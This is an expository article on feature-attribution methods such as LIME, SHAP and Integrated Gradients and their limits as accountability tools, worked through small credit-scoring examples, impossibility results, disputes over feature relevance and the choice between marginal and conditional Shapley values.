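# Feature-attribution explanations and accountability: correlated features, manipulation and explanations used as justification

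## What feature attribution computes and what accountability asks of it

Feature-attribution methods explain the output of a machine-learning model. Given a model and one case, they assign each input feature a number that represents its contribution to the prediction. Some methods do the same for a model's predictions in general. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are among the most widely used. Lenders, employers and hospitals use these numbers to justify automated decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how other people use the same numbers to audit and contest those decisions.

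Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications and refuses an applicant. The model has two yes-or-no features. Real credit models use many more, but this one is small enough to check by hand. Feature a is 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and feature b is 1 if the applicant already has a large debt. The model outputs a risk score of 40a + 20b + 20ab points, and the lender refuses anyone with 50 or more. This applicant has both a missed payment and a large debt, the case (1,1), and scores 80.

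Without the last term, attribution would need no special method, because the model would simply add 40 points for the missed payment and 20 for the debt. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, treat a feature's coefficient multiplied by its value as a reasonable attribution for a linear model, though they point out that this implicitly compares the applicant with someone whose features are all zero. The last term adds 20 points for having both features at once, and an attribution method needs a rule for dividing those points between them. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees contain too many such combinations for anyone to read them off the parameters.

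### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME generates variants of a case by keeping some of its features and removing others at random. It runs the model on each variant, gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation:

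$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here f is the model being explained, g is the simple model, z is a variant of the case x, and z′ records which features the variant keeps. The weight π falls as the variant's distance D from x grows, at a rate that depends on the width σ. The term Ω penalises complexity; in practice it caps the number of features in the explanation. The calculation needs little computing power. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 variants, in under three seconds on a laptop.

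The lender's model has only four possible cases, with scores of 0, 20, 40 and 80, so one can fit the linear model to all of them. If σ is very large, the four cases count equally, and the coefficients are 50 for a and 30 for b, with a constant of −5. The linear model then gives the applicant 75 points, five below the real score of 80. If σ is very small, the coefficients approach 60 and 40, with a constant of −20. The fit is then exact for this applicant, but the two coefficients add to 100.

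Both settings are valid. The values 60 and 40 are how many points the applicant's score would drop if one feature changed and the other stayed the same. The values 50 and 30 average that effect with the effect of the same change on someone without the other feature. But an analyst chooses σ, and the applicant sees only the result. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit badly even close to the case, and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

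### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come in that day. To work out one employee's share, compare the profit with and without that employee for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences. In a model, features take the place of employees and the prediction takes the place of profit:

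$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all n features, S is a group that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average effect of adding it on the output, over every possible order of adding the features.

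Most models cannot run on an application with blank fields, so something has to stand in for the absent features. The simplest choice is a single reference case, called a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, study this version under the name Baseline Shapley. Let the baseline be an applicant with no missed payment and no large debt, (0,0), who scores 0. With two features there are two orders:

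| Order | Points when a switches to 1 | Points when b switches to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 40 | 40 |
| b, then a | 60 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 30 |

Whichever feature comes second gets the 20 points for the combination, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 10 of them. The two values add up to 80.

Analysts often replace the baseline with a collection of cases, called the background data, and average over them. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan request. To estimate what the payment history contributes, the software runs the model with the applicant's own payment history and again with values from other people's records. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named this use of Shapley values SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), and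 the name now covers a family of methods and a software package that estimate them. The common versions compute marginal Shapley values, which fill in absent features without regard to the ones that are present. Conditional Shapley values instead use values that usually accompany the present features.

### Efficiency and the other properties

Much of the appeal of Shapley values rests on four properties. Efficiency, which matters most for accountability, means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, or minus the average prediction where background data replace the baseline. Some papers call it completeness, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. Symmetry means that two features get equal attributions if they play the same role in the model and their values match each other in the case and in the baseline. The dummy property means that a feature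 the model never uses gets zero. Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions.

Together these properties leave only one possible answer, as the lender's model shows. Linearity lets us split the model into 40a, 20b and 20ab. In 40a the debt is a dummy, so all 40 points go to the missed payment. In 20b all 20 go to the debt. In 20ab the two features play identical roles, so symmetry and efficiency give them 10 points each. The totals are again 50 for the missed payment and 30 for the debt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents the general proof along these lines. Any assignment of values to groups of features breaks down into pieces that are nonzero only when every member of some fixed group is present, and the properties determine how each piece is divided.

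Lundberg and Lee derive the same Shapley values from different axioms. Besides local accuracy, they require missingness, which means that an absent feature receives zero, and consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, its attribution must not fall. They argued that a separate symmetry condition was redundant in their setting. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) keeps a restricted form of symmetry in its uniqueness theorem.

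Efficiency means that the attributions add up exactly to the total being explained. This is useful when the size of the score matters and not just the yes-or-no decision. But efficiency constrains only the total. If the total is 80, attributions of 80 and 0 satisfy it as well as 40 and 40 do. An auditor who confirms the sum has therefore not checked how it is divided between the features.

The uniqueness result also holds only once somebody has decided what v(S) means, that is, what stands in for an absent feature. Sundararajan and Najmi list many published ways of making that decision and find that they lead to very different attributions, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is a little strong, because the theorem does remove any discretion over how to share the points once v is fixed, though it does not help a lender choose v.

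### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow another calculation, because software can compute the slope, or gradient, of their output with respect to each input. The slope at the input being explained is a poor guide to how much each feature contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so an attribution based on the slope would give no credit to the feature that produced the whole change.

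Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Suppose the lender's features can take any value between 0 and 1. At a fraction α of the way from (0,0) to (1,1), the slope for a is 40 + 20α and the slope for b is 20 + 20α. These slopes average 50 and 30 along the line, so Integrated Gradients gives the same values as the Shapley method here and also satisfies efficiency.

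Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0,0) and a case of (1,3). Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the whole output of 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the case. The Shapley calculation gives each input one half. Both pairs of attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them "somewhat subjective".

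Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work produced counterexamples to the original argument that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain properties. They supply four characterisations with more careful conditions. A more practical limit for a lender is that the method needs a model with gradients, which rules out collections of decision trees.

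### Why software estimates instead of calculating

Explaining the lender's model required four scores, one for each combination of present and absent features. Each additional feature doubles that number, so 20 features make 1,048,576 combinations and 30 make more than a billion. With 100 cases of background data, the software must run the model 100 times for almost every combination. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

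How hard it is to compute exact Shapley values depends on the type of model. With a decision tree, a program can follow the branches instead of trying every combination, and the algorithm TreeSHAP uses this to compute exact values quickly for many tree-based models. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that for linear regression, single decision trees and tree collections that output a number, the running time for baseline and marginal Shapley values grows polynomially, which usually means it is manageable in practice. For neural networks and tree collections that vote on a class, the paper proves that the problem is computationally hard, in many settings even with a single baseline. A lender that chooses a neural network therefore gives up, probably without meaning to, a fast general method for computing its attributions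 exactly.

For everything else, software samples. One approach draws random orders of the features and averages the effects, as in the table above but with a few thousand orders in place of all of them. The variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Another approach, KernelSHAP, goes back to LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted regression returns exact Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and weights each group S by

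$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The empty group and the full group have infinite weight, so the fit must match the baseline score and the applicant's score. For the lender, this means the constant is 0 and the coefficients sum to 80. Under these constraints, coefficients of 50 and 30 come closest to the two remaining scores, 40 and 20.

When there are many features, KernelSHAP runs its regression on a sample of feature groups. *PolySHAP* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Witter and colleagues in which KernelSHAP and the sampling of random orders were among the most accurate estimators. Because both methods use random samples, a second run on the same applicant can return somewhat different numbers.

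### Accountability as a relation

Many writers on algorithmic accountability use the definition that the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relation in which one party, the actor, must explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences need not be fines, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress. Bovens also argues that transparency is not enough, since an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it.

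In the lending case, the actor is the lender. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) extends the relation to three parties by adding the public to the developers or operators of a system and their regulators. A similar division fits a single refusal, with a provider that makes and explains the decision, an auditor who checks it, and an affected person. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, also requires a standard by which the forum judges the actor's conduct. For a lender, that might be a rule about which facts may count against an applicant.

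Attributions can supply part of one element of accountability, the explanation. They show how the points on this application divide between a missed payment and a debt. They do not explain why the lender chose to refuse at 50 points rather than 90, or to use these two facts at all, and the lender has to answer for those choices. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revives an older warning about organisations that blame the computer as though it were a moral agent. A letter reporting that "the model" weighed a missed payment heavily can shift blame in this way even if its numbers are accurate.

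*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) recommends that designers prioritize interpretable systems over explanations produced afterwards. The lender in the present example could easily do this by printing the formula, but attribution is mostly used for models that cannot usefully be printed. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) draw the same distinction between transparency, where people can inspect the model itself, and explainability, which adds techniques for describing a model that may stay closed.

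### Four uses of an explanation

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists winning acceptance for a system among the purposes of explanations. An explanation can win acceptance without being right, so acceptance is a poor test of whether attributions serve accountability. Four other uses matter more here, and they require different things of the same attributions.

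Wrong attributions do the least harm in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A developer can check this against the data, and loses only some time if the attribution is wrong.

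An auditor is in a weaker position because the provider may control the model, the background data and the software settings. The auditor may need to find out whether the model relies on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, which the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. For this purpose, an attribution of zero has to mean that the model does not use the feature, and the auditor needs to be able to reproduce that result.

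A person who contests a credit refusal wants to know which facts about them counted, so they can show that one is false or should not have counted. For example, a missed payment on their record may belong to somebody else with the same name. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied an applicant credit from why the applicant is not creditworthy, two questions that applicants easily confuse. An attribution can help explain why the system denied credit, but it is not evidence that missed payments make people default.

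Someone who accepts the refusal and wants to qualify next time needs to know instead how a change would affect the score. Suppose the applicant pays off the debt. Subtracting its Shapley value of 30 from the score of 80 gives 50, which is still a refusal. But an applicant with a missed payment and no large debt actually scores 40, and the lender would approve the loan.

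## Deciding which question the explanation must answer

An applicant who reads the debt's Shapley value as the effect of paying off the debt gets the direction of the change right but its size wrong. In other models, this reading can get the direction wrong too.

Take a model with a single feature, f(x) = x(2 − x), and a baseline of 0. Its output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. With one feature there is nothing to share out, so efficiency alone fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(0). SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method with the efficiency property therefore give the same values:

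| x | Attribution | Slope at x | Change in output if x rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.75 | +1 | +0.09 |
| 1.5 | +0.75 | −1 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −0.21 |

Someone who learns only that x has an attribution of +0.75 cannot tell whether raising x would raise or lower the output. At x = 2 the attribution is zero, yet the output is more sensitive to x there than at the other two points. The attributions are still correct. At x = 2, for example, the output is the same as at the baseline. It is a mistake, though, to read them as the effect of changing x from its current value.

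*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Liu and colleagues on whether cancer trials could drop some of their eligibility criteria. Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival, but that conclusion does not follow from the Shapley values alone.

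### The impossibility theorems

To find out how much attributions reveal about such changes, Bilodeau and colleagues set the problem up as a statistical test. Suppose an applicant sees the attributions for her application and must decide whether, within a fixed distance δ of her present income, the model's score rises or falls as income increases and every other feature stays the same. She may use any rule to decide from the attributions, including one that involves tossing a coin.

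Two numbers grade her rule. Specificity is the probability that she keeps to the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she picks the second when that one is true. Both are worst-case figures, so they refer to the model on which her rule does worst. If she ignored the attributions and picked the second description 30% of the time, her specificity would be 70% and her sensitivity 30%. The main theorem is that no rule based on the attributions can beat that total:

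$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

The theorem covers any attribution method that satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity. This linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For SHAP, Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for marginal Shapley values, and they expect a similar result for conditional ones but leave the proof to later work.

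The theorem also requires that the class of models the applicant is considering include every model that follows one of the two descriptions near her income and runs in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and attributions do recover the effect of a change for them. The baseline must put some weight on incomes outside the neighbourhood, and a single training example there is enough. The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, as income does, so it does not apply to the lender's two yes-or-no features.

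The proof starts with a model that depends on income alone. By efficiency, the attribution for income is the model's output for this applicant minus its average output over the baseline. Changing the model only outside a range around her income shifts that average but leaves the model the same within the range, so a suitable change can produce any attribution. One model can therefore rise near her income and another fall there, while both give income an attribution of zero. Her rule receives the same input from both models, so it picks the second description with the same probability p each time. Her specificity is then at most 1 − p and her sensitivity at most p.

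Such a pair is easy to find by hand. With a baseline of 0 and a case at x = 1.5, the models x(2 − x) and x/2 both give an attribution of 0.75, but at that point the first model's output falls as x increases, while the second's rises. The formal condition requires sloping pieces, which ordinary decision trees cannot produce, though the same construction would work with steps.

This is a worst-case result. It means that nobody can rely on the attributions for the direction of an effect without knowing something more about the model. It does not mean that the attributions for a particular credit model point the wrong way half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues add an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. These models are too simple for the main theorem to apply, but with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1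 still disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time.

### Experiments on eight datasets

Trained models might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested some. They used five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and drew 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the attributions could have predicted two things: whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

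SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME and the plain slope, sometimes did much better on tabular data but often failed too. No method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks they trained on tabular data were simple enough for a slope to be informative.

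These experiments matter more to a lender than the theorem does, because they involve ordinary trained networks and the common practice of reading attributions by sign and size. However, the tabular networks were small, and the experiments did not include collections of decision trees, so a provider that uses one would need to repeat the test on it. This is not hard, since the test consists of changing inputs and watching the output.

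### Features that do not matter to the result

A person contesting a decision may ask whether a certain fact mattered to the result at all. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a logical definition of relevance to answer this. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the person's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

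One of their examples has four yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 only if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the first three features are 1. For a person whose four features are all 1, the output is 0. Fixing the first three at 1 guarantees that output regardless of feature 4. These three features form the only minimal sufficient set, so feature 4 is irrelevant. But if all 16 possible cases count equally as background data, feature 4 has the largest Shapley value, at +0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the first three features.

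This happens because the Shapley calculation also averages over cases in which some of the first three features have different values from this person's. In some of those cases, switching feature 4 on changes the output from 0 to 1, so feature 4 gets credit for an effect that it could have on other people.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such models exist for any number of features from four upwards. *Explainability is Not a Game*, a related article, reports how common they are among all possible models with four yes-or-no features. In 1.9% of these models, an irrelevant feature ranks first for at least one case. In more than 99%, some irrelevant feature gets a value other than zero. The 1.9% is the more serious finding, because a small value on an irrelevant feature would rarely mislead anyone. However, it describes small logical functions, not the models that lenders train.

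The article also describes a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It always predicts one for honours students. For other students it predicts none, except that it predicts four for arts students from non-urban households and seven for arts students from urban ones. For an honours student who studies science and comes from an urban household, the model predicts one, and her honours status alone guarantees that prediction. Yet the Shapley value of her honours status is exactly zero, while her field of study has a value of −0.5 and her household 0.08. If the model predicted two and three for the arts students without honours, instead of four and seven, her honours status would have a value of 0.28 and rank first, even though the predictions for honours students would be unchanged. As in the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, the model's behaviour far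 from the case determines the attribution.

One reply to these examples is that they hold Shapley values to a standard they were not designed to meet. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) takes its definition of relevance from logic-based abduction, which looks for minimal sets of assumptions that account for an observation, whereas Shapley values divide a total among features. Their dummy property guarantees a value of zero only for features that the model never uses for anyone, and the four-feature model does use feature 4. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) acknowledge a similar criticism of earlier results, that some explanation methods are meant to rank features rather than select the relevant ones.

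The reply is correct about the mathematics, but it does not help a provider who presents the values as showing which facts mattered. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an earlier paper on Shapley explanations, according to which any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and an applicant would probably expect the same. The dispute has since narrowed. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) object to the usual way of applying Shapley values to models, but argue for keeping Shapley values under a new definition that they say removes the flaws.

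### Matching the tool to the use

Before choosing a tool, a provider has to decide whether to explain the score or the decision. The lender refuses applicants who reach 50 points, and only those with both a missed payment and a large debt do. Removing either fact would therefore have reversed the refusal, but the score attributions of 50 for the missed payment and 30 for the debt make the missed payment look like the main reason. If the provider explains the decision instead, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5.

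For questions about change, the most direct tool is the model itself. A single query with the debt set to 0 shows that the lender would have approved the loan. When a feature can take many values, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest sampling n of them at random from the range of interest and checking whether the output moves at any of them. This never raises a false alarm. They calculate that it detects a real effect with a probability of

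$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the feature varies by 0.05, the effect worth detecting is 0.01 and L is 1. Five queries then find the effect with a probability of 92%. An effect confined to the very end of the range is harder to hit than the formula allows, so it makes sense to query the end points as well.

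The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. SHAP can also require many queries. In their experiments, they estimated SHAP values from 100 background cases and 500 groups of features, which can mean running the model 50,000 times for one explanation.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In this example, the lender would have approved the loan if either the large debt or the missed payment had been absent. Knowing this is useful to an applicant who can pay off the debt, or whose record includes someone else's missed payment. The missed-payment counterfactual does not help an applicant who really missed one. With more features there may be hundreds of counterfactuals, so the provider should state how it chose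 which ones to show. If the purpose is to help the applicant qualify, it should also leave out changes the applicant cannot make.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a protected attribute should also start by querying the model. An attribution of zero does not show that a feature is unused. For example, the model x(2 − x) uses x, but x gets an attribution of zero at x = 2. Changing only the protected attribute in many cases is a better test. If the output never changes, the auditor has good evidence that the model does not use the attribute directly, though other features may still carry the same information.

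| Use | Question | Tool to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Which features should a developer look at first? | Attributions, followed by a direct test of each suspicion |
| Auditing | Does the output change when only the protected attribute changes? | Queries on many cases |
| Contesting a decision | Would the decision stand if the record were correct? | A query with the corrected record |
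| Qualifying next time | Which possible change would reverse the refusal? | Counterfactual explanations |

Attributions are still the right tool for showing how the difference between a prediction and a stated baseline divides among the features. A lender that charges more for higher scores might reasonably use them to show where the extra points came from. The lender would need to name the baseline and avoid suggesting that removing a feature would remove the points attributed to it.

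Queries and counterfactuals both require access to the model, which the affected person usually lacks. An applicant can ask the lender what would happen without the debt, but has to trust the answer.

### Models simple enough to read

A provider can avoid much of this difficulty by using a model that people can read. If the lender published its formula and its limit, any applicant could work out for themselves the effect of paying off a debt.

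Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, make a legal argument for models of this kind. They imagine a law school that admits students based on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. A neural network makes six mistakes on invented data for 150 applicants, and a linear model makes nine. The school uses the network and explains it to rejected applicants with a linear approximation like those LIME produces. According to the approximation, an applicant with an LSAT score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. An applicant could therefore raise her grades to the level given in the explanation and be rejected again.

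They also complain that such explanations are insincere. They compare the software to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. LIME similarly fits a new approximation to each applicant, so two applicants who compare their explanations may find that no single rule accounts for both results.

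This criticism fits LIME better than SHAP, because Shapley values add up exactly to the score and do not come from a line fitted to the neighbourhood of a case. Babic and Cohen nevertheless treat SHAP as another local approximation. Their point about guiding action still applies to SHAP, for the reasons Bilodeau and colleagues give.

Some legal scholars would say that an explanation need not be sincere. Babic and Cohen discuss Gillian Hadfield's view that a bank may justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if that reason did not lead the algorithm to refuse. They answer that people use reasons to plan, and that a reason which played no part in the decision does not help them do so. The law may have to tolerate such reasons from judges, who often cannot know their own motives, but it need not tolerate them from a lender, which can choose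 a model that can be inspected. This argument seems right for applicants who intend to apply again. It is weaker for someone who only wants to know whether the refusal was lawful, although even that person would want to know if the stated reason was lawful but the actual one was not.

The best-known case for interpretable models is a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which urges designers to use them for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. As Babic and Cohen present it, her argument begins with the point that an explanation is a second model. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere.

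Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, she finds that complex models often perform no better than simple ones when the data is well prepared. On data from Broward County, Florida, the CORELS algorithm produced a model with three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. Rudin argues that such results are to be expected where many different models fit the data about equally well, because at least one of them is likely to be simple.

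There are three main objections. The first is that some tasks have too many inputs for a readable model. A rule with 10,000 terms is too long to guide anyone, and an image model takes in pixels that mean nothing individually. The second is that readability may still reduce accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a designer who considers only readable models has fewer to choose from, and the best of these may be worse than the best model overall. The third is that a general ban on complex models would hold back useful technology while people are still learning which models work best.

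Babic and Cohen accept enough of this that they don't call for a ban on opaque models. They propose that designers use a readable model by default and move to an opaque one only with evidence that it suits the task better. In criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, they would even give up some accuracy to make the reasons visible. The default looks well suited to credit, where the inputs are mostly facts with plain meanings and a lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose. The objection about the number of inputs is much stronger for medical images.

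Readability is also a matter of degree. Many statisticians consider logistic regression readable, but its coefficients describe changes in the logarithm of the odds, and few loan applicants could use them without help. A readable model shows how one lender reached its decision, but it does not show that the decision was the only reasonable one, because another equally simple and accurate model might have approved the loan.

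## Handling correlated features

When features are correlated, two models can make the same decision about every real applicant and still get different attributions. Credit data often has such correlations. Larger loans, for example, usually come with larger monthly repayments. Anyone computing Shapley values therefore has to decide whether the values that replace absent features should preserve these correlations.

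### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Marginal and conditional Shapley values divide the credit by the same formula. They differ in v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

x with the subscript S stands for the applicant's own values on the features in S, and X with a barred S for the values that fill in the other features. The marginal version draws those values from all the background data. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the applicant on the features in S, so an applicant with a large loan gets repayments typical of large loans. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions of v are equal only if the features are independent.

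Suppose a model returns its first feature and ignores its second, so f = x₁. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and an applicant's values are (2,2). If the features follow a joint normal distribution, the average x₁ among people with x₂ = 2 is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
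| x₂ only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the marginal column, x₁ adds 2 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 2 and 0. In the conditional column, x₁ adds 2 if it comes first but only 0.4 if it comes after x₂, an average of 1.2, while x₂ adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.8. The conditional values therefore give x₂ 40% of the credit, although the model never uses it.

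This is compatible with the dummy property, under which a feature that never changes v gets zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) work through a similar case in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* and explain that the property applies to v, not to the model itself. The conditional v changes when x₂ becomes known, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

The feature the model doesn't use can get credit even when the prediction is exactly average. For an applicant with the values (0,2), the output is 0 and both marginal values are 0, but the conditional values are −0.8 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂.

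### Different explanations for the same decisions

Now suppose the two features are always equal, and consider four models. All four return 2 for the same applicant and agree on every other case that can occur.

| Model | Marginal values of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional values of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| x₂ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Average of x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
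| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 6 and −4 | 1 and 1 |

The conditional values are the same for all four models because the calculation never runs a model on an impossible case. The marginal calculation does, because it pairs the applicant's x₁ with other people's x₂, and the four models differ on those pairs. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one, which the last row may help explain. An applicant who received the values 6 and −4 might conclude that x₂ had helped her a great deal, though a model that ignored x₂ would have given her the same score.

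This matters more if x₁ is a protected attribute and x₂ is a proxy for it, meaning a permitted feature that carries the same information. If a lender replaces the model x₁ with the model x₂, nobody's score changes, but the marginal value of the protected attribute falls from 2 to 0.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, produced this effect with real data. They trained a neural network on the records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when only the entry for sex changed. The new model was as accurate as the old one and agreed with it on 98.5% of the data. The new model's marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but its conditional value was similar to the old model's.

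The zero attribution correctly shows that the sex field no longer affects the output, but the model may still distinguish between men and women. An auditor who accepts the zero as evidence of equal treatment has checked only whether the model uses that field.

A conditional value above zero is weak evidence in the other direction. In the first example, let x₁ be income and x₂ be sex. The lender uses income alone, but sex still gets 40% of the credit because it helps to predict income. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the conditional value whether the lender chose income as a substitute for sex or would have used it anyway. The auditor could learn about as much by comparing the average scores of men and women, without computing Shapley values.

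### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values with a causal argument that separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Entering a different income changes the model's input but not the person's actual income, spending or savings. So to learn how an input affects the output, one should set that input by hand and let the others vary as they do in the population. The marginal v(S) does this without requiring knowledge of how the real characteristics affect one another.

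Their experiments support this less than they might appear to. They used linear models, for which they took the correct attribution to be

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where β is the feature's coefficient and μ is its mean. The marginal values came much closer to this than the conditional ones did. But for a linear model the formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the result was bound to favour the marginal version. The causal argument has to stand without the experiments, and for questions about the model as a piece of software it does.

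Frye and colleagues object that the marginal calculation runs the model on inputs it was never trained to handle. If the calculation combines one applicant's loan of $300,000 with another's monthly repayment of $40, a neural network will still return a score, but it may be meaningless. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with a third feature that is always the product of the first two. Almost every case that the marginal calculation creates breaks that rule. A provider can also exploit such cases.

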